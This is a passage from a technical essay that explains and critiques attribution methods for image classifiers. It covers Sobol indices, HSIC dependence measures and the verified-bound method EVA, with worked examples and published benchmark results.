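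Squaring also exaggerates differences in size. If one region adds 0.3 to a score and another adds 0.1, the first region's occlusion score is three times the second's, but their Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who reads an index of 0.9 as "90 per cent of the evidence" overestimates the first region's contribution.

### From masks to a map

Calculating the indices exactly would require averaging over every possible mask, so Fel and colleagues estimate them from a few thousand model runs. They divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid of squares, which gives $d = 121$. On a 224-pixel photograph, each square is about 20 pixels wide.

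They first draw two tables of masks, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, each with $N = 32$ rows and 121 columns. Each row is one mask. The values come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws, so the estimates converge sooner.

For each square $i$ they then build a third table, $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$, by copying $\mathbf{A}$ and replacing column $i$ with the same column of $\mathbf{B}$. Row $j$ of $\mathbf{A}$ and row $j$ of $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$ are now two masks that differ only at square $i$. If the square doesn't matter, the model gives both masked images the same score. The Jansen estimator of the total index uses the squared difference between the two scores:

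$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{1}{\hat{V}} \cdot \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(\mathbf{A}_j) - f(\mathbf{C}^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the scores for table $\mathbf{A}$. The factor of one half is there because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. For the first-order index, the estimator compares $\mathbf{B}$ with $\mathbf{C}^{(i)}$, which have only column $i$ in common:

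$$\hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{\hat{V}} \cdot \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(\mathbf{B}_j) - f(\mathbf{C}^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

The model processes 32 masked images for $\mathbf{A}$, 32 for $\mathbf{B}$ and 32 for each of the 121 versions of $\mathbf{C}$, which makes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. Fel and colleagues use the total index for their maps and smoothly enlarge the grid of 121 values to the size of the photograph.

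### Results in 2021

The maps were tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks. In the table, a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50V2 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, EfficientNet | Deletion, MobileNetV2 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.370 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 | not reported |
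| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.546 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.264 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.233 |

On deletion, the Sobol maps slightly beat RISE on all four networks. They beat integrated gradients only on ResNet50V2, by 0.002. That is still a good result for a black-box method, since integrated gradients needs derivatives.

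Insertion gives a very different ranking. RISE and Grad-CAM both scored far higher than Sobol on every network, with Grad-CAM reaching 0.524 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues put this table in the supplement and argue that insertion is less relevant, because the first pixels added to a blank image have a disproportionate effect and the images at these decisive steps are far from the real photograph. The second point is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the first steps dominate deletion as well. Neither test gives an unbiased ranking, so the safest reading is that Sobol maps are good at finding the few regions whose removal hurts the prediction most, and RISE maps are good at finding regions that are enough to restore it.

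The first-order maps did much worse than the total ones, and on two networks they did worse than a random order. Fel and colleagues conclude that interactions between regions are important. But part of the gap may be noise. When a square has little effect, the estimate of $S_i$ is 1 minus a number close to 1, and with only 32 pairs of runs the error can easily be larger than the index. The estimate of $T_i$ doesn't have this problem, because the squared differences for an unimportant square are all small.

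In the pointing game, the Sobol maps beat RISE in every comparison. With ResNet50, for example, the Sobol maps had a hit rate of 89.6 per cent on Pascal VOC, compared with 86.4 per cent for RISE. On MS COCO, the rates were 57.3 and 54.7 per cent. Photographs in both datasets often show several objects. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6 per cent on Pascal VOC and 27.8 per cent on MS COCO.

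A Sobol map took 6.4 seconds on average and a RISE map took 13.2. Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of model runs, since Fel and colleagues ran the model 8,000 times for each RISE map, as the method's inventors recommend. Grad-CAM took 0.015 seconds.

Whether 3,936 runs are enough depends on how quickly the map stops changing. Using a 7 by 7 grid on EfficientNet, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol and RISE maps made from fewer runs with the same method's map after 10,000. The rank correlation after 1,000 runs was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE, and after 7,000 runs it was 0.97 and 0.73. (RISE's reference map had probably not settled either, since 7,000 runs could not reproduce it more closely.) Deletion scores on ResNet50V2 also levelled off early, from 0.151 with 492 runs to 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with the full 3,936, so a user could halve the number of runs with almost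 no loss. Fast convergence shows that the estimate is precise, but not that shares of variance are the right thing to estimate.

### Variance has no sign

Variance measures how much a region moves the score but not in which direction. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and that the dog's face adds 0.2 to the score for "dog" while the cat subtracts 0.4. The variances of these effects are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the dog's face gets an index of 0.2 and the cat gets 0.8. The map for "dog" is brightest on the cat, and a user could easily conclude that the network had mistaken the cat for a dog.

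Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant for this purpose. They occlude each square once and give the total index the sign of the resulting drop in score:

$$\hat{T}^{\Delta}_i = \hat{T}_i \times \operatorname{sign}\big(f(x) - f(x \text{ with square } i \text{ hidden})\big)$$

Covering the cat raises the score for "dog", so the cat's index becomes −0.8. The variant also separates models A and B when the baseline is white, because whitening a black pixel weakens the stripe but adds brightness.

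But the signed index can fail when regions substitute for each other. Covering one of the dog's ears leaves the score at 0.9, so the sign and the signed index are both 0, although the total index was 2/3. In a real network the score would rarely stay exactly the same, but a tiny, perhaps accidental change would then decide whether an important region counted for or against the class.

The published results for the signed variant are mixed. It had the best pointing-game score on Pascal VOC with VGG16 (89.8 per cent, against 87.7 for the unsigned maps), but with ResNet50 it scored lower than the unsigned maps, at 86.7 against 89.6. Its deletion scores on ImageNet were worse on all four networks, for example 0.145 against 0.121 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed variant for photographs with several labelled objects and the unsigned version for those with one. A user who doesn't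 know how many objects matter can draw both maps with 121 extra runs.

### The choice of masks and baseline

A Sobol index describes the model's response to one particular way of masking the image, so it can change even when the model and the image stay the same. In the example with the product $M_1M_2$, uniform masks gave first-order indices of 3/7 each and an interaction of 1/7. If each square is instead either fully visible or fully hidden, with equal probability, all three shares are 1/3. If each square is fully visible nine times out of ten and fully hidden otherwise, the interaction drops to about 5 per cent.

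This choice had a large effect when Fel and colleagues applied the method to text. They explained the predictions of BERT, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews, and tested the signed maps by deleting the top-ranked words. Masks that removed half the words on average gave a deletion score of 0.598, which improved to 0.553 when the masks removed 10 per cent and to 0.527 when they removed 5 per cent. The last score was slightly better than the 0.531 from leaving out one word at a time. Their explanation is that removing half of a review often removes the words on which the verdict depends.

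The baseline matters just as much, as Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris found with a network that detects manipulated faces (*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, 2025). Sobol maps usually blur the masked squares, but a blurred patch on a face is unlike the detector's training images, so a change in its output may be due to the blur. They instead added invisible noise to a copy of each fake image until the detector labelled the copy "real", then used that copy to fill the masked squares.

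To compare the maps, they attacked the three top-ranked segments of each image with similar noise and measured the detector's remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy means the map had found more important segments. For one type of fake, accuracy fell from 0.313 with the blurred baseline to 0.152 with the new one, but for another it rose from 0.512 to 0.555. The test also somewhat favours the new baseline, because both the mapping and the testing give more weight to places where faint noise changes the detector's answer. Tsigos and colleagues point out that the two steps differ, since they alter the whole image when making the map and only a few segments when testing it.

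*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to fill in a missing feature: with a fixed baseline, with values drawn from the data regardless of what is still visible, or with values drawn to match what is still visible. Only the third accounts for how neighbouring parts of a photograph go together. But if the regions themselves are the random inputs, this makes them dependent. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), the variance decomposition is then no longer unique, and a Sobol index can't be read as a percentage of variance explained. Fel and colleagues avoid this problem by making the masks random and keeping them independent, but they then have to run the model on patchwork images unlike any real photograph.

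Changing the replacement can also reveal something about content. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared two replacements in the language model GPT-2 small, using a variance measure modelled on the total index. One set a component's output to zero, and the other swapped in the component's output from another prompt. For an early component that helps to complete sentences such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping had 2.3 times as much effect as zeroing. Ordinary deletion had ranked this component ninth out of 24.

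Guo and colleagues then varied whether the two prompts shared a subject or a relation. The index was 0.214 when they shared neither, 0.172 when they shared the subject and 0.081 when they shared the relation, so the component mostly carries information about the relation. A comparable test on an image of a fox would replace its ears with another fox's ears of the same colour but a different shape, although someone would still have to decide which property to hold fixed.

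### Shapley effects and dependence measures

Total indices count an interaction once for every region involved, so they don't add up to 1. Shapley effects, which apply the idea behind Shapley values to variance, do. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) explains that when inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the product example, each square gets 3/7 + 1/14 = 1/2. With independent inputs, a Shapley effect lies between the first-order index and the total index, but it may not when inputs are correlated. The Shapley values used by SHAP divide up the score instead of the variance and, unlike Shapley effects, can be negative.

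A larger practical change came from replacing variance with a measure of statistical dependence. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. They draw $p$ masks on a 7 by 7 grid, with each square either visible or hidden, and ask for every square whether masks that agree about it also tend to produce similar scores. The estimate is

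$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_i = \frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(K_i H L H)$$

$K_i$ records which pairs of masks agree about square $i$, $L$ records how similar the model's outputs are for each pair, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity measures, the true HSIC is zero only if the square and the output are independent. If a square makes the output vary more without changing its average, its first-order Sobol index is 0 but its HSIC is positive.

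HSIC's main advantage is that it needs fewer model runs. It uses the same masks for every square, so it needs $p$ runs where the Sobol estimator needs $p(d+2)$ for comparable precision. Novello and colleagues used 764 runs for a fast version and 1,536 for a more accurate one. On ResNet50, the fast version took 0.96 seconds, compared with 5.3 for Sobol and 8.4 for RISE. Its deletion score of 0.106 was better than both, and its insertion score of 0.470 was better than Sobol's but well below RISE's 0.554.

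In this newer comparison, RISE also beats Sobol on deletion for ResNet50, scoring 0.114 against 0.121, which reverses the 2021 result. But all eight Sobol scores for deletion and insertion match the 2021 figures to three decimal places, although the new test used 1,000 photographs instead of 2,000. Novello and colleagues probably reused the 2021 scores, in which case the two methods were not tested on the same images. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, and it shows that a difference of 0.006 means little.

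HSIC also works for object detectors, which predict a box as well as a label. On YOLOv4 it took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 seconds for a version of RISE adapted to detection. In one photograph, the detector labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand large vision models, scored participants' clicks against RISE maps, then repeated the analysis with HSIC to check its conclusions. The brightest point of an HSIC map nearly always fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map. The six models ranked similarly under both methods (rank correlation 0.714), but with so few models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.111). Both methods hide random parts of the image, so they may also share errors.

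### Which regions work together

A total index shows that a square interacts with others but not with which ones. Sobol indices for pairs would show this, but an 11 by 11 grid has 7,260 pairs. HSIC makes the search cheaper because it can reuse the masks it already has. Novello and colleagues choose the similarity measure so that the effects of single squares can be subtracted cleanly:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{i \times j} = \mathrm{HSIC}_{(i,j)} - \mathrm{HSIC}_i - \mathrm{HSIC}_j$$

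In a photograph of a puma, the most important single square covered the eye and forehead and scored 8.2, while the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2. An ordinary heatmap would miss this interaction because it scores each place separately. Novello and colleagues picked their examples for clarity and say that not all images show significant interactions.

The puma result doesn't show that the network looks for a pair of whiskers. An interaction between two regions can mean that either one is enough or that the model needs both, as the dog's ears illustrate. In the original example, either ear was enough for a score of 0.9. If a model instead needs both ears for that score, and gives 0.3 when either is hidden, the indices don't change. With each ear visible half the time, the first-order indices are again 1/3, the interaction is 1/3 and the total indices are 2/3. HSIC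 can't separate the two models either, because swapping "visible" and "hidden" turns one pattern of scores into the mirror image of the other. Two or three direct queries to the model would tell them apart. The interaction also doesn't show what the model detects in the whisker squares, which contain fur, the edge of the muzzle and perhaps some background as well as whiskers.

### Varying properties instead of regions

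Sobol indices can be computed for any inputs that a user can vary independently, not only image regions. *FACE* (2025), for example, applies total indices to concepts. If the inputs are visual properties, the indices measure how sensitive the model is to those properties, which a map of regions can't show.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, took one photograph of a weld and made 1,000 versions with different brightness, rotation and tilt. They fitted a polynomial to the classifier's output and calculated the Sobol indices from its coefficients. Tilt alone accounted for 37 per cent of the variance, brightness for 17 and rotation for 11. Interactions made up the rest, the largest being the 16 per cent for brightness and tilt together. (The text of the paper gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness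 and of rotation, but in its table that is the value of their interaction.)

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) applied similar indices to the units inside three networks to find which units respond most to each kind of alteration. They then damaged those units and checked whether the network began to favour the classes their analysis had linked to the alteration.

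These indices can't show where in the image a property matters, and they cover only the properties that someone thought to vary. They also depend on the range of variation, just as a map depends on its masks. Bahr and colleagues ran a second test on a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's car plants, using 100 real photographs taken at angles covering a full circle and in light ranging from darkness to 7,000 lux. Rotation alone accounted for 37 per cent of the variance, brightness alone for 23 per cent and their interaction for 40 per cent. The same classifier could have quite different indices in a plant with steady lighting and emblems that are never more than a few degrees off.

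## What does a verified bound on perturbations guarantee?

A Sobol map is based on a few thousand masked images, and the model might behave differently on untested ones. A photograph divided into 64 segments, each either visible or hidden, has more than $10^{19}$ masked versions. If every pixel can also take intermediate values, the number is practically unlimited.

Searching for the worst image helps, but the search can miss it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a small network that correctly read a handwritten eight. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still read the worst image the attack had found as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limits found an image that the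 network read as a two.

A verified bound is a limit on a model's output that is mathematically proven to hold for every image in a perturbation set, including images never run through the model. The set usually contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a chosen radius $\epsilon$. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) describes EVA, a method that turns such bounds into a saliency map. Fel's thesis presents EVA as the first attribution method with formal guarantees. Those guarantees cover the numbers used to compute the map, but not the map's ranking of the pixels.

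### Bounds through a network

The simplest way to get a verified bound is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It starts with the lowest and highest value of every pixel and calculates the lowest and highest value of every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes the weighted sums $Wx + b$, and each of its inputs lies within a distance $r$ of a midpoint $\mu$. The midpoints and distances for its outputs are then

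$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can simply be applied to both ends of the interval.

The two-pixel model that outputs the larger pixel value is a network with one ReLU neuron:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Let the pixels be 0.5 and 0.4, and let each change by up to 0.1. The neuron's input, $z = x_1 - x_2$, starts at 0.1 and can change by up to 0.2, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the interval is 0 to 0.3. Adding $x_2$, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, gives a bound of 0.3 to 0.8 on the output, whose true range is 0.4 to 0.6.

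The interval is too wide because the last step treats the neuron and $x_2$ as unrelated. To reach 0.8, $x_2$ would have to be 0.3 inside the neuron and 0.5 outside it.

Linear bounds keep track of such connections. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

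$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

CROWN sets $a$ to 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the lower line as close to the ReLU as possible. In the example, the lines are $z$ and $0.75z + 0.075$. Substituting $x_1 - x_2$ for $z$ and adding $x_2$ gives

$$x_1 \;\le\; \max(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.075$$

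The left side is never below 0.4, and the right side is never above 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.65. These bounds are much closer to the true range than those from intervals.

In a deep network, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the pixels, using the upper or lower line of each neuron depending on the sign of its weight. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the output, each a weighted sum of the pixels whose extremes are easy to calculate. Such methods are called linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that derives the bounds automatically for networks of almost any design. The software can work backward from the output, as CROWN does, or forward from the pixels.

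Suppose a user needs to know whether the two-pixel model's output always stays above 0.35. The linear bounds prove that it does. The intervals cannot prove this, because their lower limit is 0.3. Both methods are sound, meaning that whatever they certify is true, but incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a true claim.

A sound bound can be too loose to be useful. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the calculation between two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals for some intermediate steps. This moved the bounds by 4 to 6 units for a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits and by 750 to 792 units for a six-layer one. All the bounds were still true, but those for the six-layer classifier were so wide that they are unlikely to rule out any class.

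Computing an exact answer usually takes too long. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that an exact solver could need several hours for a network with 300 neurons. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000. Branch and bound is a compromise that splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and computes new bounds for each case until they give a definite answer or time runs out.

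The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds, won the field's annual competition in 2026. It entered every benchmark, including ones based on a VGG-16 network and a vision transformer. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe verification as an open problem. According to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, these methods work very well when the change to each pixel has its own limit, but getting tight bounds for large networks is still difficult when the limit applies to the total (Euclidean) size of the change.

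Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Using intervals alone, they proved that the error rate under such changes could not exceed 2.92 per cent, and a far slower solver lowered the limit to 2.23 per cent. For networks trained in the ordinary way, they could prove nothing useful in the time allowed. On small ImageNet photographs, training for verification raised the error rate on unaltered images from 48.84 to 84.04 per cent. A user who wants tight bounds may therefore have to explain a less accurate network than the one they wanted to understand.

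### Adversarial overlap and EVA

EVA starts from a quantity called adversarial overlap. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The overlap is the largest lead that any other class $k$ can gain over $c$:

$$\mathrm{AO}(\mathcal{B}) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B},\; k \ne c} \; S_k(x + \delta) - S_c(x + \delta)$$

If it is negative, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Calculating it exactly is too hard for most networks, so Fel and colleagues use a verified upper bound. They take the highest possible score of each rival, $\overline{S}_k$, and subtract the lowest possible score of the predicted class, $\underline{S}_c$:

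$$\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(\mathcal{B}) = \max_{k \ne c} \; \overline{S}_k(\mathcal{B}) - \underline{S}_c(\mathcal{B})$$

To score a region $u$ of the image, they fix its pixels at their original values, let all the others vary, and see how far the bound falls. Let $\mathcal{B}_u$ be the changes that leave $u$ alone:

$$\mathrm{EVA}_u = \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(\mathcal{B}) - \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(\mathcal{B}_u)$$

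A high score means that the prediction is much harder to overturn when the region can't be perturbed. The first term is the same for every region, so a 12 by 12 grid needs 145 bound calculations. EVA doesn't need a baseline, so black regions don't score zero just because they are black. The user has to choose the radius $\epsilon$ instead, and a different radius can give a different map.

Fixing a region and varying the rest is roughly the opposite of occlusion and has the opposite weakness. In the dog example, the score is 0.9 as long as either ear is visible and 0.3 when both are hidden. Suppose a rival class always scores 0.5 and the allowed changes are large enough to hide an ear. When both ears can change, the overlap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Fixing one ear keeps the dog's score at 0.9, so the overlap falls to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Each ear is therefore assigned the full reduction of 0.6, whereas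 occlusion assigned each ear 0.

Now suppose the model needs both ears and its output drops to 0.3 when either is hidden. The overlap is again 0.2, but fixing the left ear doesn't help, because hiding the right one still overturns the prediction. Both ears get an EVA score of 0, although occlusion would give each of them 0.6. EVA therefore distinguishes two models that have the same Sobol indices, but it can give a region a score of zero just because the prediction has a weak point elsewhere.

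The bound can also be loose because the rival's highest score and the predicted class's lowest score may come from different images. Suppose a rival's score ranges from 0 to 1 and the predicted class always scores exactly 0.5 more. The rival always scores lower, so the true overlap is −0.5. But the rival's highest score is 1 and the predicted class's lowest is 0.5, so the bound is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Gowal and colleagues reduce this problem by merging the subtraction into the network's last layer and bounding the difference directly.

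### Verified bounds for the stripe and brightness models

In the stripe and brightness example, the left column is white, the right column is black, and both models give the image a score of 1. Let a rival class have a fixed score of 0.5, and let every pixel change by up to 0.3. For now, pixel values may go below 0 or above 1.

Every weight in both models is either 0.5 or −0.5, so the worst change to one pixel lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Changing all four lowers it by 0.6, to 0.4, and the overlap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If one pixel is fixed, the score can't go below 0.55, so the overlap falls to −0.05. Every pixel's score is therefore 0.1 − (−0.05) = 0.15, and the EVA map for both models is

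$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unlike occlusion with a black baseline, this map shows that both models depend on the two black pixels. It still can't distinguish the stripe detector from the brightness meter, and tighter bounds wouldn't help, because these are already exact.

However, the two models reach their lowest scores on very different images. The stripe detector's score falls to 0.4 when the left column darkens to 0.7 and the right column brightens to 0.3. The brightness meter's score is lowest when all four pixels darken, which puts the right column at −0.3, a value darker than black that no image can have.

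If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, nothing changes for the stripe detector. Its overlap is still 0.1, and the image with columns of 0.7 and 0.3 really does overturn its prediction. The brightness meter can now lose only the 0.3 that comes from darkening the white pixels. Its score stays at 0.7 or above, its overlap is −0.2, and its prediction is certified for the entire perturbation set. Its map also changes:

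$$\text{Stripe: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Brightness: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0 \\ 0.15 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The models can now be distinguished only because the perturbation set has changed. Fel and colleagues define their set only by the size of the change and don't require valid pixel values. A verifier using such a set can fail to certify a prediction because of an image that could never exist.

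### What the bounds certify

Each overlap value is a true upper bound, as long as the whole calculation uses verified methods. If the bound is negative when a region is fixed, that region is a sufficient pixel set, meaning that no change to the other pixels within the allowed radius can alter the prediction. In the four-pixel example, any single pixel is sufficient when the others change by up to 0.3.

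The EVA score is a difference between two upper bounds, and such a difference doesn't bound the true difference in either direction. Here is a case with two regions, the face and the lawn, where the verifier happens to be looser when the face is fixed:

| | True overlap | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Face fixed | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lawn fixed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Score of the face** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
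| **Score of the lawn** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All three bounds are valid, since each is above the true value. By this measure, the face is four times as important as the lawn, but the EVA map shows the lawn as twice as important as the face.

Upper and lower bounds together could certify some parts of the ranking. The term with nothing fixed is the same for every region, so the face ranks above the lawn if the true overlap is lower with the face fixed than with the lawn fixed. Any altered image that leaves the lawn unchanged gives a lower bound on the true overlap with the lawn fixed. If an attack finds such an image with an overlap of 0.35, and a tighter verifier proves that the overlap can't exceed 0.2 with the face fixed, then the face is certainly more important than the lawn. EVA uses only upper bounds, so it can't make this comparison.

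Fel and colleagues also prove two theorems about EVA, but both proofs use the exact overlap instead of the bound. One theorem is about Robustness-$S_r$, which measures the smallest change to the top-ranked pixels that alters the prediction. From a certain number of pixels on, EVA's ranking is the best possible by this measure. The proof also assumes that there is a single closest image with a different prediction and that the radius equals the distance to it.

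The other theorem concerns input stability. If the class scores have a steepness of at most $L$ and the image moves by at most $r$, the EVA score changes by at most $4L(\epsilon + r)$. This limit doesn't go to zero when $r$ does, so it allows two almost identical images to have quite different maps. The exact overlap has a tighter limit. Moving the image by $r$ changes each overlap by at most $2Lr$, so the score of a region changes by at most $4Lr$. Neither limit applies to the maps EVA actually produces, because the looseness of the bounds can also vary between images.

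A proved bound applies to an idealised version of the network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Different software can therefore give different predictions for an image very close to the border between two classes. In their competition, a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 in a network's output now counts as a possible rounding effect. Rounding probably wouldn't invalidate an overlap bound of −0.05, but it might invalidate one of −0.000001.

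### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other attribution methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST network had five layers and was more than 98 per cent accurate. The CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers and was 75 per cent accurate. For ImageNet they used VGG-16, a much larger standard network, and replaced part of the verification with sampling. For the deletion, insertion and μFidelity metrics, they replaced pixels with random values.

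| Measure | MNIST: EVA | MNIST: best other method | CIFAR-10: EVA | CIFAR-10: best other method | ImageNet: EVA | ImageNet: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.185, SmoothGrad | 0.164 | 0.171, plain gradient | 0.070 | 0.051, SmoothGrad |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.736 | 0.633, plain gradient | 0.290 | 0.326, Grad-CAM++ | 0.289 | 0.285, Grad-CAM++ |
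| μFidelity (higher is better) | 0.428 | 0.378, plain gradient | 0.352 | 0.157, RISE | 0.048 | 0.154, RISE |
| Robustness-$S_r$ (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.061, Greedy-AS | 0.025 | 0.013, Greedy-AS | 0.758 | 0.612, Greedy-AS |

EVA did best on MNIST, where it clearly won on three of the four measures. Greedy-AS won on Robustness-$S_r$ every time, but it has an unfair advantage on that measure because it builds its maps with the same kind of attack that the measure uses. On CIFAR-10, Greedy-AS also took 4,618 seconds to produce a batch of maps that EVA produced in 12.7 seconds.

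The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. EVA is third on μFidelity in the table, although the text says it is second. Its score of 0.048 is close to no correlation, and it is behind RISE at 0.154 and Grad-CAM++ at 0.054. EVA was fifth of the eleven methods on deletion and first on insertion by only 0.004. Each map took about 65 seconds, around five times as long as a RISE map.

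On MNIST, Fel and colleagues also compared ways of computing the bounds. LiRPA can work in two directions, "forward" and "backward". The tightness column gives the average overlap bound with nothing fixed. A lower value means a tighter bound, because the true overlap is the same in every row.

| Bounds | Tightness | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-$S_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
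| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward (CROWN) | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

They conclude that tighter bounds give better maps and expect EVA to improve as verification methods improve. The table mostly supports this, although forward bounds were much tighter than IBP bounds and did slightly worse on all four measures. This is expected if the ranking depends on differences between bounds, since a method can tighten all the bounds without making the differences more accurate. With IBP alone, EVA's μFidelity was 0.222, well below the plain gradient's 0.378, so most of EVA's advantage on that measure came from the tightest bounds.

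All the average bounds are positive, partly because the radius is so large. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, each pixel could change by up to 0.5. If pixels range from 0 to 1, every digit's perturbation set contains the same uniform grey image. The network can assign that image to only one class, so the grey image changes the prediction for any digit originally assigned to one of the other nine. With such a large radius, EVA measures how badly a prediction can fail but seldom certifies that it can't fail. Many of the images in the set also look nothing like digits, which is a problem with occlusion too.

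Fel and colleagues also tested a version of EVA that estimates the overlap from random samples, with no guarantee, which separates the effect of measuring overlap from that of verification. On MNIST, the verified version did better on deletion, insertion and μFidelity, but slightly worse on Robustness-$S_r$. On CIFAR-10, the sampled version did better on both μFidelity (0.397 against 0.352) and Robustness-$S_r$ (0.022 against 0.025). Much of EVA's performance therefore comes from measuring how far a prediction can be overturned when a region is fixed, rather than from verifying the measurement. Verification made the method 11 to 15 times faster, because one bound calculation replaced many runs of the model.

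### The sampled version for ImageNet

For VGG-16, the verified methods were either too slow or too loose, so Fel and colleagues combined random sampling with verified bounds. They split the network at its second-to-last layer, which has 4,096 neurons. They ran randomly altered copies of the photograph through the first part and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of those neurons. They then passed these ranges through the rest of the network with verified bounds.

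The sampled ranges are generally too narrow, because random samples rarely include the most extreme images. In the two-pixel example, the neuron's input can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, but a handful of samples might only give values from 0.02 to 0.21. A proof that starts from the narrower range doesn't cover an image for which the value is 0.3. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows, because independent random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, whereas in the worst case they all move the neuron's input in the same direction.

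The verified part then errs in the opposite direction, because it allows the 4,096 neurons to take any combination of values within their ranges, including combinations that no image would produce. The final number can therefore be above or below the true overlap, and the user can't tell which, so it isn't a verified bound for the photograph.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the guarantee to explain large models. But in their results table, which includes ImageNet, they describe EVA as the only method guaranteed to have searched the whole perturbation set, which is true only for the two small networks. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, criticise hybrids of formal and statistical methods, such as EVA, for often failing to preserve the mathematical properties of an explanation.

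### Adding or removing a stroke

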